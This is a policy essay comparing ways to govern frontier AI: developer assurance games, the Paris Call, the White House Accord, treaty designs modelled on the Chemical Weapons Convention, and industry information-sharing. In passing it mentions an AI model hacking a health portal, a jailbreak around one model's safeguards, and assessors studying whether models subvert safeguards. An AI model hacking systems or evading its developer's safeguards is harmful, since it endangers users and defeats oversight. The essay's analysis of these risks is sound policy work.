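Even decent monitoring leaves a problem of trust. Suppose there is no penalty and *p* is one-half. If B cheats by secretly racing, an honest A gets 1 on average, because half the time it finds out and gets 2, and half the time it gets nothing. If A cheated too, it would get 2. Let *q* be A's estimate of the chance that B is honest. Honesty is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) to A, and cheating is worth 3.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so A does better by being honest only if *q* is more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player wants to cooperate as long as it is confident enough that the other will.

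Real developers have somewhat more freedom than A and B. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic chose to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, with no matching promise from a rival. The company also introduced a 14-day trial period in which it will not use a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. A company can evidently accept a short delay on its own. The game better describes long or open-ended pauses, which could make a company lose the lead.

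Detection is the harder part in practice. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, training data and staff, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

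The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September, the access an employee has. A rival that has slowed down needs to know within the month whether OpenAI has slowed down too, but the assessors will study whether models might subvert their developer's safeguards, and they will report some time afterwards.

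A shared metric would help. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. If developers agreed to stop at a given level until they could monitor their models reliably, an outsider could at least compare a model's score with that level. Someone independent would still have to run the test on the developer's best model rather than on one the developer chose to show.

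The game requires that both companies be bound and that someone check their compliance, but not that either sign an international text. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in the United States, so Congress could impose the same limit on both and send inspectors. Amodei reached this conclusion himself in his essay of 30 November, as quoted by Ya Libnan: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

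Company promises are more useful between developers based in different countries, such as OpenAI and France's Mistral, when their governments have not agreed on anything. They are less useful when a strong rival stays out. If a third company would take the lead while two others slowed down, slowing down might be worth so much less to those two that both would rather race.

### What the signatories promised in Paris

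The Paris Call of November 2026 is the best test so far of what companies will sign next to governments. Macron hosted the meeting from the Élysée, his official residence, and around 50 people took part, many of them by video. According to the list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories were:

- **governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway;
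- **companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia;
- **civil society:** LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute of international relations.

Global News also named Japan among the governments that endorsed the text, apparently by mistake, since Japan is not on the official list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did attend. Libnanews (2026) reports that she supported more technical cooperation and stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Sakana AI is a Japanese company, which may have added to the confusion. Japan could still join, because the text remains open to new signatories.

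Few of the ten companies are frontier developers. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly are, and Microsoft and Mistral train their own large models. Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others made, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Synthesia makes video software. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

*Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), a report in the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color, has the fullest summary of the promises. The table sorts them by who has to act.

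| Subject | Developers | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Help to build a common framework for testing models and managing risk; let qualified independent experts test their models | Help to build the same framework |
| Publication | Tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and known risks; publish test results that are not sensitive | Publish test results that are not sensitive, in the same format and the same public repository |
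| Incidents | Improve early warnings and reports of serious incidents, including loss of control | Do the same; open confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| Control | Build mechanisms to interrupt a model; strengthen internal oversight | Oversee compliance with national safety standards |
| Liability | Take responsibility according to their role | Clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders |

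Each developer now tests its models in its own way, so outsiders struggle to compare the results. A common format for reporting them would help even if nobody enforced it. The governments' promise on liability could matter more than anything the companies offered, because people harmed by a foreign developer's model often cannot tell whom to sue or where. Companies would also benefit from knowing what they might have to pay for.

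The wording is weaker on safety standards, where it matters most. The signatories promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but only those that competent national authorities have set or recognised. Developers already have to obey strict standards in countries that have them, and a developer whose home state has not regulated frontier models can sign without changing its conduct there.

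The Paris Call also does not give the companies the assurance they say they need. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, points out that the Call sets no shared risk limits. No developer promises to slow down if its rivals do, or to stop training at an agreed level of danger. The companies promise to build mechanisms for shutting a model down, but they have not agreed when they would have to use them.

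The official versions even differ on verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification" as areas that need immediate results. The Canadian version has the same sentence without verification. The difference has little practical effect, because the sentence describes what participants agreed was urgent and obliges no one to act. But the assurance argument depends on verification, and it is unclear which wording the companies saw.

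Libnanews also found no timetable or penalty in the Élysée's communiqué, and BetaKit wrote that it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. If OpenAI had signed the same text before June, Australia would have had stronger grounds for complaint after the Medicare incident, but it would still have had no deadline to cite and nobody to complain to.

### Was it a first?

According to ABC Color, the French presidency presented the Paris Call as the first text to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Read literally, that is wrong, because companies had already made the Seoul Commitments, which the Paris Call cites as groundwork.

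Governments and companies have also signed commitments together before. Both signed Macron's 2018 Paris Call and the 2019 Christchurch Call, in which governments and online platforms made separate promises about terrorist content. In 2020, an Italian minister signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics with Microsoft, IBM, a Vatican academy and a UN agency. At the 2023 Bletchley summit, governments and leading developers backed a joint plan for testing frontier models, but the British hosts issued it as a chair's statement, which nobody signed.

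This was probably the first text on the safety of frontier models that heads of government and the leaders of frontier developers signed together, though most of its promises are familiar from earlier texts.

By contrast, no company signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Finland's president and Norway's prime minister had launched seven weeks earlier, on 21 September. The 22 political leaders who endorsed it asked for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards and verify compliance, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, endorsed the call 11 days after his government learned about the Medicare portal.

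The leaders asked for more in September than the companies accepted in November, but no developer has promised to do what the leaders asked, and the September text is no more binding than the Paris Call. The developers did sign the Paris Call, which journalists and governments can quote back to them.

### The reaction

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, also criticised this. He told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". He thinks voluntary standards for AI have already failed.

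The signatories of the Paris Call described their aim as laying "the necessary foundations", and they listed a clear and predictable regulatory framework among the things everyone at the meeting agreed were needed. On that reading, the Paris Call is a step towards regulation and should be judged by what governments build on it. This defence would be more convincing if the text set governments a deadline.

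A week after signing the Paris Call, OpenAI brought in its outside assessors, which fits the promise of independent evaluation. But according to thezvi, OpenAI presented this as fulfilling the White House Accord, the voluntary agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September, so it is weak evidence that the Paris Call changed anything.

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who attended the Paris meeting but did not sign, plans to put AI at the forefront of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He has also called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Hassabis endorsed that call on 30 November and said he looked forward to working with governments on it. His company has not signed the Paris Call, and his endorsement doesn't commit it to anything because nobody has drafted the pact yet.

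## The case for treaties between states only

Supporters of a state-only treaty want governments to promise one another that they will control frontier AI, without developers as signatories. Each government would then carry out its promise through a law that companies would have to obey. The case depends on who can compel a company, who answers to the public, and what a company gains by signing as a government's equal. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), former presidents and prime ministers, Nobel laureates and AI leaders argued that a government's first responsibility is to protect its citizens, and that governments have the power to close the gap in AI governance.

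### The order to Anthropic

The US order that took Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026 is the clearest recent evidence of governments' power over AI companies. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived on 12 June and told the company to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

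CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying, and they were offline by the next day.

Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, later reported that the reason was a jailbreak Amazon had found, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that was said to give that model the capabilities of the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. In late June, the government let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then, according to a letter quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026), Anthropic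 had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks" in the models.

The US government used existing national security powers, which required neither a treaty nor the company's consent, and the developer complied within a day even though it disagreed with the government. No foreign government could have done this, and no voluntary code has had a comparable effect on a frontier model.

The order is weaker evidence that governments use this power well. The letter gave no details of the security concern, and the warning came from a company that invests in Anthropic, supplies it and competes with it. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Gold took the episode as a sign that the United States had no consistent rules for AI.

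The order also failed to protect people in other countries, who lost access without any say in the decision. Two days later, European AI Forum's *No Surprise, No Wake-Up Call* (2026) demanded an emergency summit on Europe's dependence on American models. According to Uppsala University (2026), such countries can either depend on the states that control frontier AI or limit their use of it and risk falling behind. Unless it promises otherwise, the home state uses its power for its own benefit. A treaty could give these countries something better if the home state promised them that it would use that power against agreed dangers and explain itself when it did.

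### Accountability and standing

A government that makes a bad treaty can lose an election. In most democracies, parliament has to approve important treaties, and judges can review the law that carries them out. A developer's directors answer to shareholders, and the public has no vote on whether they keep a safety promise.

This argument is weaker for governments that do not hold free elections, and incomplete even for those that do. American voters can punish an American government, but most people who use Claude live elsewhere. A treaty partly makes up for this, because those users' governments would negotiate it and could complain of a breach.

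The objection to companies signing as equals is that they could later use their status to resist regulation. If a company is a full party, governments may need its agreement to tighten the rules. It can threaten to withdraw when a new model makes a promise inconvenient. It might also use the text against a later regulator. Foreign investors sometimes argue before arbitral tribunals that a government broke specific assurances, and a developer could present a jointly signed standard as an assurance that it would face no stricter requirements. By contrast, the tobacco control convention requires governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

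The objection is strong when developers vote on the rules, but much weaker when they only sign a promise. The ten companies that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026 gained no vote and no veto, and Bremmer and Suleyman did not want companies to have the same rights as states.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention reaches private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, is the best working example of states controlling private industry by treaty. Its drafters faced a problem similar to the one AI presents. Chemicals that go into weapons also go into plastics, pesticides and ink, and private companies make most of them. Phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War, is now used to make polyurethane foam.

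No chemical company is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each member state promises never to make, hold or use chemical weapons, and it must pass criminal laws that forbid the same acts by anyone on its territory and by its citizens abroad. In Britain, a person who makes a chemical weapon can go to prison for life.

In ordinary industry, a company counts how much of certain chemicals it makes or uses in a year. If the amount is above a threshold, which is lower for more dangerous chemicals, the company reports to its national authority, an office that every party to the treaty must have. The authority sends a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's agency in The Hague. The OPCW then selects plants to inspect and notifies the government, which has to let the inspectors in.

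| What the plant makes | Example | Declare above (tonnes a year) | Inspectors may visit above (tonnes a year) | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close precursors of weapons | Thiodiglycol, used in ink and mustard gas | 1 | 10 | 48 hours |
| Chemicals with large civilian markets | Phosgene | 30 | 200 | 120 hours |
| Organic chemicals not on the treaty's lists | Many solvents | 200, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 | 120 hours |

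Some especially toxic chemicals have much lower thresholds than those in the table. Nerve agents such as sarin have the tightest rules. A country may hold no more than one tonne of these and similar agents in total, and only for purposes such as research, medicine or protection.

In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections. Roughly 5,000 sites were open to inspection, so inspectors visited about one in 20. They went to the more dangerous plants more often, but most of the visits, 169, were to plants making unlisted organic chemicals, because there are so many of them.

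The treaty also limits how often inspectors can visit a country's less dangerous plants (the lower two rows of the table). The yearly maximum is three visits plus 5% of the number of such plants, up to a limit of 20. A country with 100 of these plants can receive eight inspections, or 8% of them, while one with 1,000 can receive 20, or 2%. Countries with the largest industries therefore receive the fewest inspections relative to their size. Copying this rule for AI would favour the United States and China. However, a country has far fewer large data centres than chemical plants, so inspectors could realistically visit all of them.

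### Trade secrets and expertise

Chemical companies worried that inspectors would pass their secrets to competitors. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore restricts inspectors to the information they need, and OPCW staff must keep what they learn confidential even after they leave. A special commission hears disputes over leaks. In the most intrusive inspections, a government can cover equipment or close certain rooms if it offers another way to answer the inspectors' question.

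AI developers would be harder to reassure than chemical companies. A chemical inspector can often confirm that a plant is not making a nerve agent without learning how it makes its legitimate product. An inspector who wants to know what a training run will produce may need to see the code, the data and the model itself, the developer's most valuable secrets. Stealing a model's weights also gives the thief a working copy of the model, whereas using a stolen chemical recipe still requires building a plant.

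AI companies don't have to be parties to a treaty to supply the expertise that governments are often said to lack for writing rules on frontier AI. Governments also lacked much of the expertise for the Chemical Weapons Convention, so they asked the chemical industry for help without making companies parties. Companies hosted trial inspections during the negotiations, and in 1989 Australia held a conference in Canberra where governments and chemical companies discussed how the treaty could work. The main American trade association later lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. It had a commercial reason to do so, because the treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

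Governments have begun to build similar expertise in AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that the British and American AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, jointly evaluated OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Developers claim they are better than governments at drawing out what their own models can do. They may be right, but they also have an interest in not finding dangers. A law that gives government testers access to the model and requires the developer's engineers to help them would deal with both problems.

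### Where the chemical treaty fails

Governments, rather than companies, have caused the most serious failures of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria joined in 2013, and OPCW investigators concluded that its air force used sarin and chlorine after it joined. Routine visits to commercial plants would not have stopped a government that hid its own weapons. Any party can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another party's territory at short notice, but no party did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

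Some governments were also slow to write the Chemical Weapons Convention into national law, or did so only in part. The United States passed its main statute in October 1998, more than a year after the treaty took effect, and inspections of American industry began only in 2000. The statute lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and prohibits inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. More than two decades after the treaty took effect, only about three-fifths of parties had laws covering all its main requirements.

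An AI treaty could work even if some countries were slow to legislate, because most countries have no frontier developer. A ten-year delay would matter little in a country without large data centres, but the treaty would fail if the United States took that long.

### Three designs for AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, believe artificial superintelligence would kill everyone if anyone built it with current methods. The website of their 2025 book includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would stop states and companies from trying to build superintelligence. Its drafters say they are not experts in international law and that many of their numbers are guesses.

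The draft treaty borrows the structure of the Chemical Weapons Convention, with a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat, and cites the OPCW as a precedent. States would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations performed in training). This limit is strict, at a tenth of the 10²⁵ FLOP that the EU's AI Act uses to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, so the draft would forbid training any model in that category.

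A developer would need approval before starting a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Its government would send the training code and an estimate of the compute to a new International Superintelligence Agency, which would also get supervised access to the data. The developer could start if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend the deadline or order a pause at any point during training. Smaller runs would need no approval.

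The draft's rules on chips follow from these limits. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move to a declared and monitored site within 120 days. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second. At full speed, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner of unmonitored chips could not train a forbidden model quickly. OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten minutes if they could all work on one run at full speed.

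Scholefield and colleagues propose a less drastic alternative, a conditional AI safety treaty. Developers could train a model above a compute threshold if government safety institutes were convinced that it posed no unacceptable risk. Otherwise, the states would have to make sure that the developer paused. The institutes would set the threshold. Earlier proposals for it range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

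*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a system called jurisdictional certification. An International AI Organisation would set standards and check whether each state's laws and regulators met them. It would certify states rather than companies, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines. Certified states would bar imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and stop exporting specialised chips to them.

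| | Draft superintelligence treaty | Conditional AI safety treaty | Jurisdictional certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer must | Stay below 10²⁴ FLOP; submit code and wait for approval above 10²² | Open its models to testers during training; pass audits of its security and management | Get a national licence to train above a compute threshold |
| Chip owners and cloud companies must | Move large clusters to monitored sites | Identify customers and report how much computing they use | Refuse to serve unlicensed developers |
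| Main check | International agency | National safety institutes, perhaps with international inspectors | International body audits the state; the state supervises companies |
| If a developer breaks the rules | Its state must halt the training | Its state must pause development | Its state must act or risk losing certification |

In all three designs, the state has to stop the developer. The designs differ most in how much an outsider can see for itself. Under jurisdictional certification, the international body could do most of its work without seeing a developer's code, which makes it the easiest design for companies to accept. But a state with good laws on paper could keep its certificate while ignoring what a favoured company was doing.

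The conditional treaty faces a different problem, because the tests it relies on are not yet good enough. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's statement that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. If the institutes insisted on proof of safety, the treaty would become a ban, but if they accepted whatever tests existed, they might approve a dangerous model. Their decision would then depend on who has the burden of proof. Luca Righetti, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who wrote two earlier treaty proposals, want developers to show that it is safe. Scholefield and colleagues lean towards Miotti and Wasil's view, since it is the institutes that have to be convinced.

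Scholefield and colleagues cite a warning that a national institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. China would then have to trust the American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa. The chemical weapons treaty avoids this problem by sending international inspectors, and they suggest that an international body could carry out inspections for the same reason.

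The draft superintelligence treaty relies least on trust or new science, because chips and electricity are easier to measure than a model's goals. But it would require governments to stop the business of some of the world's most valuable companies because of a danger that many of the governments' advisers think unlikely or distant.

### States that refuse to legislate

A treaty cannot directly bind a state that does not join, so each design needs a way to deal with outsiders. Parties to the draft superintelligence treaty would deny AI chips to these states and help one another prevent superintelligence from being built there. Trager and colleagues rely on trade restrictions, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also contains. Since 2000, its parties have generally not been allowed to trade close precursors of weapons with countries outside it.

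Some evidence supports using trade as an incentive. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reviewed studies of treaties in 2022 and concluded that most treaties had not had their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were more successful, as were treaties that could be enforced. Scholefield and colleagues cite the review and consider trade one of the two most promising incentives for an AI agreement, along with sharing the benefits of AI.

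Trade pressure works best against a small state that wants access to a large market. It would push a Gulf state to regulate its developers if Europe and the United States were certified. But if the United States were uncertified, the other states would have to give up American models, which many of their companies depend on.

### The Council of Europe's compromise

Some governments would join a treaty only if it left them free to decide how to regulate companies. The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Scholefield and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty on AI.

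Each party has to apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies that act for them. For everything else companies do, a party can either apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" with the same aims. It states its choice in a declaration when it signs or ratifies, and it can change the declaration later.

Letting each party choose "appropriate" measures made it easier for states with very different laws to sign. The EU can use its AI Act, while a state without an AI law can point to its consumer or discrimination law. But one party may regulate a developer strictly while another does little, and both can claim to be complying. A breach is also hard to prove, because other states first have to show that the measures a party chose were not "appropriate".

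The convention mostly leaves out frontier development. It does not cover national defence, and it generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before most of the convention's duties applied.

The EU, Britain and the United States signed the convention on the day it opened, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025. But signing does not bind a state to the convention's duties. The convention takes effect only after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and a year after it opened it had not reached that number. Leaving the treatment of companies open made the convention easier to sign, but ratification was still slow.

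### From red lines to the September statement

In September 2025, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN. More than 200 prominent people, including senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do. According to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025), they wanted the agreement to build on companies' voluntary commitments and enforce them. The French Center for AI Safety (2025) argued in its press release that separate national efforts would not be enough for a technology that crosses borders.

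A year later, the leaders of Finland and Norway called for control of frontier AI. The 22 leaders who first endorsed the call came from the European Commission and 20 countries, ranging from Germany, Spain and Canada to Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They asked UN members to explore an institution that would set standards, verify compliance and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

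Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed international body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged member states to explore the idea. But the leaders behind the proposal set no thresholds and created no agency, and Hindustan Times notes that the leaders of Britain, France, China and the United States were not among them. President Trump told the General Assembly the same week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

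Altman and Amodei, who head two frontier developers, both asked for international standards or checks when they briefed the Security Council on 23 September. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation systems that would let states assess frontier models for themselves. These requests fit a state-only treaty well because governments would do the checking.

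AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks the September call was a distraction. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions.

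Treaties can be slow. Diplomats worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade, and it took over four more years to come into force. A narrower treaty could be faster, or states could begin with a framework convention, which sets out general duties and leaves the details to later protocols. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal to list those protocols at the start, with a timetable for negotiating each one, so that states don't stop at a vague first agreement.

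Governments can also pass the laws that a treaty would require before they agree on the treaty, and some of the leaders who signed in September have power over a developer. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said his country was working with others on AI regulation. Asked whether Canada was leading, he pointed to laws at home, including proposed rules on chatbots. Without waiting for the UN, Canada could go further and require Cohere to submit any frontier model to independent testing before release, as its prime minister had just asked of companies everywhere.

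## The case for voluntary commitments led by companies

Supporters of company-led commitments think nobody knows enough yet to write good laws for AI developers. They want developers to write their own safety rules, pay outsiders to check them, and revise them as models change. Some expect legislation to follow once it is clear which rules work, while others hope to avoid it.

### Reasons to let companies write the rules

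Supporters of company-led rules, like supporters of joint texts, cite the developers' expertise. President Trump made this argument to reporters in September 2026, saying that the models are too complex for outsiders to inspect easily (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Developers employ most of the people who know which tests are worth running, but the chemical weapons negotiations showed that governments can use an industry's expertise without letting it make the final decision.

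Companies can also write a new rule within weeks, though they can loosen it just as quickly. In the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to stop their models from hacking into other systems. Infosecurity Magazine links that promise to a series of incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed. Legislators rarely move that fast. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and those rules took effect only in August 2025.

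A law passed early may also fix the wrong standard. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for systemic risk is an example. Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) a model uses at each step and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in its training data. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Yet DeepSeek built its R1 model on V3 with fairly little extra compute, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming.

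The EU had partly prepared for this by letting the Commission change the threshold and designate models that fall below it. The example is therefore a good argument against rigid laws but a weaker one against laws a regulator can update.

Binding rules may favour large companies too. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a developer with $5 billion in revenue would spend 0.4% of it on compliance, while one with $50 million would spend 40%. However, legislators can exempt small developers, and voluntary standards can also put small developers at a disadvantage. If the largest companies agree on best practices among themselves, customers may come to expect those practices from smaller rivals that had no say in them.

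The argument for voluntary commitments with the most political weight in Washington is that American law does not bind Chinese developers, so strict rules at home could help them catch up. But a voluntary rule burdens a company as much as a legal one if the company keeps it. The competitive advantage of a voluntary rule is that the company can drop it when a rival gains ground, so other countries cannot rely on it.

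### Supporters with different motives

The Trump administration mainly wants to protect America's lead in AI. On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order that asks developers to give the government access to their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) notes that the order rules out using this scheme to create mandatory licences, and that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Companies had asked for 14 days, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly warned him that even this voluntary scheme would slow innovation and help China.

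Ten days after signing the order, the same administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its newest models. It evidently prefers voluntary rules for routine oversight but is willing to compel companies when it sees a threat to national security.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is more suspicious of that power. Its analyst Juan Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the White House Accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions about frontier AI unanswered. He was warier of the June order, under which officials help choose who gets early access to a model. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes his warning that this could lead to "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. His concern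 has some basis, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic has sued to overturn the label.

The companies disagree about what should come next. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it, but he wants a legal mandate to follow. Trump still opposes federal legislation.

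### The White House Accord

Trump signed the accord, formally titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

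The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised. On 3 December, the companies and the White House's AI task force agreed on deadlines for these layers. The table combines the promises with the deadlines reported in LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* and Head Topics' *White House Sets AI Safety Milestones for Tech Giants*.

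| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use; prevent unintended hacking | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
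| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Oversee the controls, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Each company chooses its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government appoints no auditors and that the accord sets no common method of testing. The auditor also assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could confirm that an alarm goes off at the level of danger the company chose without asking whether that level is too high. Common minimum standards would help if they specified that level.

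The auditor reports to the board committee. None of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings or show them to a government. The committee's members must be independent, but at Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors.

The company has to fix any failure an auditor finds, but it does not have to stop training the model, delay its release or warn anyone outside the company. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce the promises, which Trump called "morally binding".

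The companies wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would take the steps whether or not anyone required them. On the most favourable reading, the accord is an experiment in which six companies can try different controls and auditors, and Congress can later require whatever worked best. But the accord doesn't give Congress the right to see the results, which it needs in order to learn from the experiment.

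There has been some progress since September. The task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). In November, OpenAI presented its agreements with four outside assessors as fulfilling the accord. The December deadlines are more useful than the original wording because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date. Their legal status is less clear. LaCasse calls the deadlines binding but knows of no penalty for missing them, and Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), calls the accord "nonbinding".

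The accord is only loosely an international commitment, since all six companies and the only government involved are American. Better controls would protect foreign users too, because the companies offer largely the same models everywhere. But if an American model broke into another Australian health portal, the accord would give Australia no right to see the auditor's report or even to be told about the incident.

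### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Four of them already do similar work through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The forum brings its members' safety staff together to compare methods. It publishes reports on questions such as how to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and what a safety framework should contain. This saves each company from solving the same problem alone and gives outsiders a rough idea of normal practice. The forum also helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research, with part of the money coming from charitable foundations.

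Its most practical service is an agreement to share information, which the members signed by March 2025. The agreement covers flaws in models and their safeguards, attempts to attack or misuse them, and dangerous capabilities. A trick that gets past one company's safeguards often works on another's, so an early warning can protect several models. In June 2026, Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which is the kind of discovery the agreement is meant to cover.

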